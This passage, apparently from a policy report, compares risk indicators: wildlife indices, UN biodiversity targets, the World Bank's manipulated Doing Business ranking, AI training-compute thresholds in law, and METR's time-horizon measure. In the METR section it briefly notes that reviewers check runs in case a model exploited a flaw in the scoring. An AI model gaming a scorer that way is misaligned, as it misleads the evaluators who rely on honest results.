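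Taking out only the worst cases raises any average, so the first result doesn't prove that wildlife is doing well. It does show that the same headline could describe a world where most populations are shrinking or one where a few have collapsed. To tell these apart, Leung and colleagues divided the data into 57 groups, such as the freshwater birds of one region, and fitted a statistical model that separated extreme trends from typical ones. About 1 percent of populations belonged to clusters of extreme decline and 0.4 percent to clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6 percent showed no overall global trend.

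That average of the typical populations also hid serious losses. Freshwater mammals, freshwater birds and land birds of the Indo-Pacific were in strong, widespread decline. In a later summary, *All is not lost for biodiversity*, Leung and Hargreaves estimated that 17.5 percent of groups were in widespread decline and that roughly 15 percent of populations were declining strongly even within largely stable groups.

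Most of the extreme trends came from series with few measurements. Excluding every series with fewer than ten data points removed all but two of the extreme clusters, but it also discarded 52 percent of the data. It is unclear whether this makes the result more accurate. Some short series may show a false collapse because the animals left the survey area. But wildlife may also be declining most in poorly monitored regions, and excluding short series would then hide real losses.

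Later critics focused on how the index is calculated. In 2021 Falko Buschke and colleagues used simulated populations to show that random fluctuations can push the index down when the real trend is flat. They estimated that this exaggerated the global decline by almost 10 percent, but still found a substantial decline. In 2024 Anna Toszogyova and colleagues in Prague identified several mathematical steps that together make declines look larger relative to increases. One difficulty is that zero has no logarithm, so when a population disappears, the software must replace the zero with some small number. The choice of number affects how far the index falls.

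The managers of the index have accepted some of this criticism and disputed the rest. Robin Freeman of ZSL co-authored Leung's paper. When the 2022 edition reported a decline of 69 percent, he said his team had removed a tenth of the data as a test and still found a decline of about 65 percent. According to the 2026 report, a global average hides local detail, and about half of the populations are stable or increasing. WWF also points to three other measures that are getting worse: the risk of extinction, the intactness of ecosystems and the rate of documented extinctions. Together they are good evidence that nature is in decline, but they don't support the 73 percent figure in particular, because each measures something else.

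### The headline indicators that governments chose

In December 2022, 196 governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. They rejected a single number and attached 26 headline indicators, plus a set of yes-or-no questions about national policies. The indicators include the extinction risk of species, the extent of natural ecosystems, harmful subsidies, and the number of companies that disclose their effects on nature. Countries may use the Living Planet Index as a supplementary measure, but it is not a headline indicator.

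According to the CBD (2022), an indicator could qualify if it was already available, was being developed, or could be developed. Governments therefore committed themselves to some indicators that nobody yet knew how to produce. There was reason for caution, because countries had largely ignored the CBD's recommended indicators before. *Uneven use of biodiversity indicators in 5th National Reports* found that only a fifth of the indicators in an earlier round of reports matched the CBD's.

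The first full round of reports was due in February 2026. CBD's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), issued that July, drew on reports from 129 countries, about two-thirds of the members. The share of countries that supplied data ranged from 7 to 78 percent across the headline indicators. No country reported on all of them, and two indicators still had no working method. Most of the data could not be compared over time. The review concluded that the headline data were not representative or consistent enough for firm conclusions about collective progress.

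It nevertheless gave each target an overall score from 0 to 1. Half of the score came from indicators and half from governments' assessments of their own progress, adjusted for how much of the global target their national plans covered. The table lists the three highest-scoring targets, then the three for which the most countries supplied figures.

| Target | Countries with some quantitative data | Overall score |
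|---|---|---|
| Resilience to climate change | 18% | 0.75 |
| Sustainable and legal use of wild species | 33% | 0.67 |
| Access to data and knowledge | 24% | 0.63 |
| Protected areas | 65% | 0.38 |
| Threatened species | 68% | 0.25 |
| Funding | 68% | 0.13 |

Fewer than one in five countries had any data on the target that scored best. The well-measured targets may be harder to meet, but someone who sees only the scores cannot tell real progress from missing data. The opposite mistake is also possible because, according to a 2026 CBD draft recommendation, a gap in a country's data does not necessarily mean that the country has done nothing.

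Carbon Brief summarized the draft review in its own headline, *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026). The final version appeared in October, when over 70 percent of members had reported. According to CBD's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026), fewer than half of the national targets that governments had assessed were on track. At the end of that month, governments met in Yerevan, Armenia, and agreed on priorities through 2030. CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists better monitoring, cuts to harmful subsidies and more support for developing countries among the priorities.

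### When there is no common unit

Greenhouse gases have a common unit because they all trap heat, but there is no physical basis for comparing a number of orchid species with a hectare of mangrove. Anyone who wants a single number for biodiversity must either measure one aspect and ignore the rest, or combine several using weights that others can reasonably reject. A list of separate indicators avoids that choice, but 26 are too many for the public to follow, and so far too many for governments to report in full.

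AI risk has the same difficulty. Deaths or financial losses could be a common unit for many accidents and some misuse, but they would not capture a gradual loss of control over AI systems that had not yet hurt anyone. The experience with biodiversity favors using a handful of separate measures, limited to those that several organizations can already produce, and publishing the spread of results beside any average. If one model in a hundred is dangerous and the rest are harmless, the average will show little of the danger and the median will show none of it.

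## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking: influence and manipulation

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, ranked up to 190 countries and territories in its annual *Doing Business* report by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a local firm. Many governments changed their laws to improve their rank, whereas atmospheric CO2 became famous without forcing governments to change course. The 2006 edition was the first to rank every economy it covered. The Bank ended the series after the 2020 edition, following reviews that found staff had altered data under pressure from their superiors.

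### From days and fees to a rank

The report covered ten topics, including starting a business, getting construction permits, paying taxes and closing an insolvent firm. For each, the Bank collected facts about a standard case, such as how many days and procedures it took to register a company. Most of the data came from each country's largest business city, according to the Quality of Government Institute in Sweden. For eleven countries with over 100 million people, including China and India, the report also covered a second city.

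The World Bank's *Ease of Doing Business Score and Ease of Doing Business Ranking* explains how staff turned these facts into a rank.

1. They placed each measurement on a scale from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best, and kept both ends of the scale fixed for five years. If the best country needed 1 day for a task and the worst 101 days, a country that needed 21 days scored 80.

2. They averaged the scores within each topic, then averaged the ten topics with equal weight.

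3. They sorted countries by the result, which Land Portal, a website for land data, says they rounded to two decimal places.

Many countries had almost the same score. In the World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* rankings, Ghana was 118th with 60.0 points and Argentina was 126th with 59.0. One more point, which Argentina could have gained by improving its score on a single topic by ten points, would have lifted it about eight places. Near the bottom, where scores were further apart, Eritrea needed 8.6 more points to climb one place. A country could also improve its score and still fall in the ranking if countries ranked near it improved faster.

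### How far the ranking moved governments

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) presents several kinds of evidence that governments responded to the Doing Business ranking. In news stories from 2016, senior officials of 26 countries cited it, and half of these countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Vladimir Putin, for example, wanted Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

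More than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with a committee made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees climbed about 1.03 places per reform, against 0.55 for the rest, which suggests that they picked reforms that did more to raise their rank. But this comparison doesn't prove that the ranking caused the reforms. A government that already wants to deregulate is more likely to set up a committee, and Doshi and colleagues had no record of when each committee began.

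They also tested whether reform sped up when the full ranking appeared in 2006, using the time, cost, minimum capital and number of procedures needed to start a business in 134 countries. All four were already falling. After allowing for that trend, only cost and procedures showed an extra drop from 2006, of about 5 and 2 percent at first, and the statistical evidence for both was weak. The Bank had introduced its scores gradually, which makes a sudden effect hard to detect. It also ranked every country at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison.

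An experiment by Doshi and colleagues gave clearer evidence about the effect of the rank itself. They recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States and gave them all the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed emerging economy. They told one group that the country ranked 30th and another that it ranked 130th, and gave a third group no rank. The first group rated their likelihood of recommending investment 1.1 points higher than the second did, on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with no rank, a rank of 30th made hardly any difference, while a rank of 130th lowered the rating by about one point.

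Because only the rank differed between the groups, this is good evidence that a bad rank can deter investors who know little else about a country. Real investors know much more, and Doshi and colleagues stress that the experiment doesn't prove that a better rank attracts money. Many governments were motivated simply because they believed it would.

Two of the three researchers had already studied another rating, the annual report in which the United States assesses how other countries deal with human trafficking. In *Politics by number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime when the report included them, and also when it placed them on a "watch list". However, American officials chose which countries to include and which to warn, so those countries may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their laws. The United States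 can also withhold some aid from the countries it rates worst, so it is hard to separate the effect of a bad rating from the effect of threatened aid cuts. Passing a law also does not show that trafficking declined.

### Reforms aimed at the score

India is the best-documented case of a government targeting the items the ranking scored. After Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, he set out to raise India from 130th place to 50th, and later aimed for 30th. About a month after he announced the plan, a government department published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's indicators almost item by item. Officials cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1, for example. India later climbed thirty places in a single edition and ranked 63rd in the 2020 edition.

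Doshi and colleagues concluded that the government made these reforms largely to improve India's rank, though they took no view on whether the economy benefited. Faster registration helps anyone starting a firm, and India also pressed its states to adopt a 98-point plan, which went beyond the two cities in the Bank's data. But a government could gain points by changing official rules even if firms saw little difference. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of the official rules with the Bank's own surveys of firms, which found that the rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones.

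That makes gaming possible but doesn't show how common it was. Critics accused Georgia of gaming the ranking when the country set out to rise from 100th to the top 20 in two years. Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming across countries in several ways and found no systematic evidence. Governments clearly aimed at the score, but it is much less clear how often they did so at the expense of better policies.

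India's government even created a ranking of its own states. In one edition, Modi's party led seven of the top ten states, which could reflect either closer cooperation or political favoritism. A publisher invites suspicion of favoritism when it has a stake in the results, as the World Bank also did with its ranking.

### How the Bank altered its own data

In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told The Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then withdrew the claim. In *Chart of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought the accusation was probably wrong but didn't trust the numbers either. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer later wrote that events had justified his concern about how easily people could manipulate the ranks.

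Staff reported irregularities in other countries' data in June 2020, and the Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, the lawyers, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), described changes to four countries' data.

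| Edition | Country | Change to the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three items, on starting a business, credit and taxes | Score rose by nearly one point; 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Treatment of debts; time needed to comply with value added tax | Overtook Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | A tax item, to match the Saudi change | Rank unchanged |
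| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms left out | Score fell by nearly two points; off the list of most improved countries |

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining about their country's rank. A manager had already approved the report for printing, with China down from 78th to 85th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, then asked staff to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. Staff next considered counting only the higher-scoring of the two Chinese cities in the report, but the same rule would have helped China's competitors.

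They finally searched for items that were open to "reasonable question" and where a change would do the "least damage" to other data. One was a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so staff could give China more credit without changing other countries' scores. Three such judgments raised China seven places in the ranking.

Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered improper changes, but thought his aides had probably acted on what they believed he wanted. Georgieva denied asking Simeon Djankov, her adviser and a founder of the report, to get involved. She publicly disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021).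 By then she headed the International Monetary Fund. Its board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job.

Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators found his colleagues more credible because emails supported their account. He said two senior officials responsible for the Middle East had prompted the Saudi change, but both denied it. He defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms because he doubted they were real, although his staff had confirmed most of them. The investigators did not accuse Chinese or other government officials of wrongdoing.

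Employees complied because they believed the orders came from the top and feared for their jobs. They had few written rules to cite if they refused. The Bank also sold advice on business regulation to governments it ranked. Saudi Arabia had large contracts for it, and the country's rise in the ranking would have made the advice look effective. Machen and colleagues warned that such sales could look like a "pay-to-play scheme".

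### The successor

On September 16, 2021, the Bank released the investigation and canceled *Doing Business*. It published the first edition of a replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), in 2024. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies and gives each one separate scores for the quality of its regulations, its public services, and how well both work in practice, instead of one overall rank. The third score relies mainly on surveys of firms, which make it harder for a government to gain points by changing a rule on paper. Greece has the second-best score for regulations but ranks 45th on the third score.

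The Bank also publishes its detailed data, its methods and the tools to reproduce its results. These safeguards are expensive. The 2025 edition drew on almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms, and the Bank surveys firms in each country only every three years, so the practical scores are slow to reflect changes. In October 2026 the World Bank announced that the first full cycle of surveys had covered 164 economies. It plans to publish an edition on all of them by the end of the year.

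Countries are still being ranked, even though the Bank dropped the overall rank. The 2025 edition sorts countries by score on each of the three measures, and some of its charts use the average of the three, on which South Korea leads with 78.2 points. The headline of Lawder's Reuters report on the first edition, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, named the countries in the "top spots". Governments are also paying attention to the scores. In 2026, Ghana's government met company leaders and Bank staff to discuss the country's weak scores, MyJoyOnline reported.

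### Data, money, audits and ranks

The World Bank collected the data for *Doing Business*, judged the doubtful cases and calculated the ranks, and its leaders saw the results before publication. Machen and colleagues recommended that nobody outside the team see the ranks until the report was final. An indicator of AI risk would be more vulnerable to manipulation, because AI companies hold much of the relevant data about their own systems. If they also choose which results to release, the indicator could be misleading even if its publisher follows every rule.

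The publisher's income matters for the same reason. An organization that sells testing or advice to AI companies has a motive to score its customers generously. Public money doesn't remove the problem. The World Bank belongs to the governments it ranked, and it was asking them for capital when it changed China's data. Funding from several sources that cannot see the results early or delay them would be safer.

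Open data alone would not have exposed the change to China's rank. Staff had altered the underlying figures, so anyone who repeated the calculation with the published data would have got the published rank. An auditor also needs the earlier versions and a record of who made each change and why. Outside auditors should also choose for themselves some of the doubtful judgments to check, since a change that looks reasonable on its own may have been made because staff were looking for ways to raise a score.

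Publishing values with their margins of error, instead of ranks, would have shown Ghana and Argentina as nearly equal and made a one-point change less tempting. It would probably also have reduced the report's influence. Bank staff defended the single rank in 2005 by arguing that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Report cards that compare AI companies can use the same rivalry, but a measure of overall AI risk has no competitors to rank. If a law imposes duties above a certain value, however, a company just over that limit will have as much reason to look for a few debatable items as the Bank's staff had with China.

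## Training compute: the number already written into law

Training compute looks the most like atmospheric CO2 of any available AI measure. It is physical and countable, because chips use electricity to carry out every multiplication and addition. A developer knows roughly how large the total will be before training starts, months before anyone can test the finished model. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models fall under special safety rules.

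### Counting the operations

Researchers estimate the compute for pretraining with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations. *N* is the number of active parameters, the adjustable internal numbers the model uses to process each piece of text. *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Reading the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

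For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) by 20 percent but reach only 12 percent of California's threshold of 10^26. To exceed California's threshold with the same training data, it would need more than 830 billion active parameters.

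The developer can check the result against its hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, and large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that maximum. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about 35 days to finish the run. Two competent people with the developer's records should therefore get similar totals. Outsiders seldom have those records, because companies keep the size of their models and datasets secret from competitors. This makes training compute harder to verify independently than atmospheric CO2, which any country can measure.

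### What the laws do at their thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute would lead one to expect, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, notes that the European and Californian rules both use a compute threshold but differ in almost every other respect.

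California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer of such a model to publish basic information when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

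New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, described in *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

The 10^26 figure goes back to an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and share the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still proposing federal rules in November 2026, including a revised FRONTIER Act.

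California may soon change its threshold. The California Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that a model will qualify, and whether outsiders can verify it. On November 18, 2026, the state also published broader recommendations, including baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, and the power to order an emergency shutdown (summarized in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature had not acted on them by early December, so the legal threshold was still 10^26.

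### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

The growth of training runs is one of two trends that change what a fixed threshold covers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, a developer whose training runs use 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 18 months. The law firm Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more and more developers could come within the law's scope, including ones no longer near the frontier.

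The other trend is algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same performance from less compute. Better network designs, cleaner data and improved training methods contribute to it. Epoch AI's researchers also estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

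| Time from now | Compute needed if it halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 | 0.07 × 10^25 |

On the middle estimate, a developer could reproduce that capability in two years with an eighth of the compute. In three years, a developer could stay just below 10^26 and train a model that would take about 23 times as much compute with today's methods. That far stronger model would be exempt from all the duties, even though the legal threshold had not changed. Atmospheric CO2 doesn't have this problem, because a CO2 molecule absorbs as much radiation now as it did in 1958.

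These estimates use models from before 2024 and cover only how well a model predicts text, not what reinforcement learning adds. Recent gains may have been faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a staff member of METR, which evaluates frontier models, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to compute efficiency rather than to more compute.

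Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year by the measured rate of progress, but there may be no single rate to use, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The design might save 10 percent in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Researchers who measured the improvement only on small runs would badly underestimate its effect at the frontier, where the threshold matters.

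### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

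Anthropic had made a similar disclosure about a single model in 2025. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. It added that future models would be much bigger. The new statement shows that many later models became much more capable without crossing the 10^26 threshold.

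Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. "Most" may include small models such as Claude Haiku, which nobody would expect to exceed 10^26, so the important claim is that some frontier models also stayed below the line. McCandlish did not name them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the wording allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more.

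The disclosure shows that a model can advance the frontier while staying below 10^26 operations, the threshold California set to identify frontier models, but it doesn't show that anyone can train the strongest model of December 2026 below that threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it set no limit on the speed of its research.

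SB 53 does not require a report at release or notice of a critical safety incident for a Claude model below the 10^26 threshold, though it encourages developers to report such incidents. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had also left the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believed that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than they did, though he could not see their figures, and said that publishing its own put it at a competitive disadvantage. Asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models does not obviously serve Anthropic's interest. However, investors like to hear that a company trains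 its models efficiently, and Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

A threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's and cover the example model with 100 billion active parameters, but it would be a temporary fix. A tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about 27 months of progress if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, and only about 17 months if it halves every five.

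The disclosure also affects plans for international agreements. Some would let companies share better training methods openly, assuming inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. BackslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough, or soon would be. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so another developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. That would take 50,000 H100 chips about two months at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A project of this size is hard to hide, but one that needed a tenth as many chips would be much easier to conceal.

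### What counts as training

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, so each update to a model adds to its total. If the first version took 9 × 10^25 operations and each update takes 4 × 10^24, the third update pushes the total over the threshold, even though it may change the model very little.

RL compute is harder to count than pretraining compute. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which takes about 2*N* operations per token. The developer then trains it on some or all of these attempts, which takes about 6*N* operations per token. A second model often grades the attempts. SB 53 does not make clear whether the grader's compute counts toward the total, so two honest developers could report different totals.

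Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The EU's AI Act expressly counts the compute used to produce this text toward the total. California's definition does not mention it, so the same model could have different totals under the two laws.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the small one has 30 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, although it may inherit much of the large model's ability. Counting the large model's training as well would put every small copy above both thresholds, however weak the copy is. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a separate rule for distillation, which covered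 distilled copies of frontier models if the compute for making them cost more than $5 million.

Training totals also leave out inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it runs. Models can now solve harder problems by reasoning for longer or trying many approaches, so the same model may be harmless with little inference compute and dangerous with a lot. A law based only on training compute would treat both cases the same. In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who recommends that companies test models at several inference budgets and consider inference compute when deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

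Even the basic unit, the arithmetic operation, varies, because chips can use 16 binary digits (bits) per number or, faster and less precisely, 8. California's threshold counts both kinds of operation equally. Nesov says that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8 bits as with 16, whereas older chips were twice as fast. A developer that switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic could therefore have a lower official total while using the same chips for the same time.

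Developers make most of these choices for ordinary technical reasons, so a compute total can become a less accurate measure of risk without anyone trying to game it. But a developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could easily do so by moving work from pretraining into producing synthetic data, distilling a larger model, or relying more on inference. An outsider who knew neither the model's size nor its training data would be unlikely to notice.

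### A first filter or a total for each company

Supporters of compute thresholds never claimed that compute measures risk exactly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and should base decisions about safeguards on what that examination finds. Regulators can apply this filter before training begins, when there is no model to test. The threshold also spares small companies from having to prove that they are harmless. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation credits the compute and revenue thresholds with giving SB 53 a clear and narrow scope, although it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better.

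A false alarm means only some unnecessary tests for a developer, whereas a strong model that falls below the threshold may get no outside examination. A compute threshold should therefore sit well below the level at which danger is likely. That was easier when only enormous training runs produced capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could bring riskier models below the 10^26 threshold. It noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would fall below it, even though a US government test found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

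Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for a lower compute threshold and for a second way to bring models under the rules, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also wants regulation to consider models' actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Compute would remain a filter, but regulators would again have to judge capability, and avoiding that judgment is the main attraction of using a single physical number.

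Compute is also a poor headline indicator for the public. Few people have a feel for the difference between 10^25 and 10^26, even though one is ten times the other. It is also unclear which direction is bad. A rise in the largest training run may mean that a stronger model is coming, while a fall in the compute needed for a given capability means that more companies, governments and criminals can afford that capability.

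Measuring each company's total compute would avoid some of these problems. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. A company cannot reduce its total by moving work from one model to another or from pretraining to RL. Outsiders can also estimate the total without the company's help. Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large data centers.

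But the total also includes the compute that serves customers. If a company doubles its number of users, it needs many more chips even if its models stay the same. To follow the pace of research, the public would need to know how each company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes such a breakdown, and Hashim and colleagues mention a possible legal cap on the share that goes to research and development. Satellite images cannot show that share, so a regulator would need access to the companies' internal records to enforce such a cap.

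## Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index: single scales of capability

Regulators who want to judge a model by what it can do, rather than by the computation used to train it, need a way to measure capability. An ordinary benchmark stops being useful once the best models saturate it, but two organizations publish scales designed to last longer. The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one index.

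### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software work. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, took a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30 took eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

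1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The first version drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

2. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

3. METR gives the model tools for running code and has it attempt each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

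4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If *p* is the chance of success, *h* the 50 percent horizon and *t* the length of the task, the curve is:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success, and *β* sets how steeply they fall as tasks get longer. In the simplest case *β* is 1, and the odds equal the horizon divided by the task's length. The table applies this to a model with a 16-hour horizon.

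| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

So a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent is a 4-hour horizon at 80 percent, and about 10 minutes at 99 percent. Real curves fall a little more gradually. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50 percent, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. A forum user, tdo (2025), noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99 percent because measuring it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

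The 50 percent is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and error bars

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the best model's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly 50 minutes. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

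In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, fixed or removed faulty ones, and retested 14 models. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
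|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, the time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, even though the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore account for much of an apparent acceleration.

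The estimates for single models are rough as well. METR (2026) put the historical margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and saw no point in caring whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. The estimates also depend on the software that runs the tests. On the same tasks, the model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old system and 78 minutes with a new one. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting.

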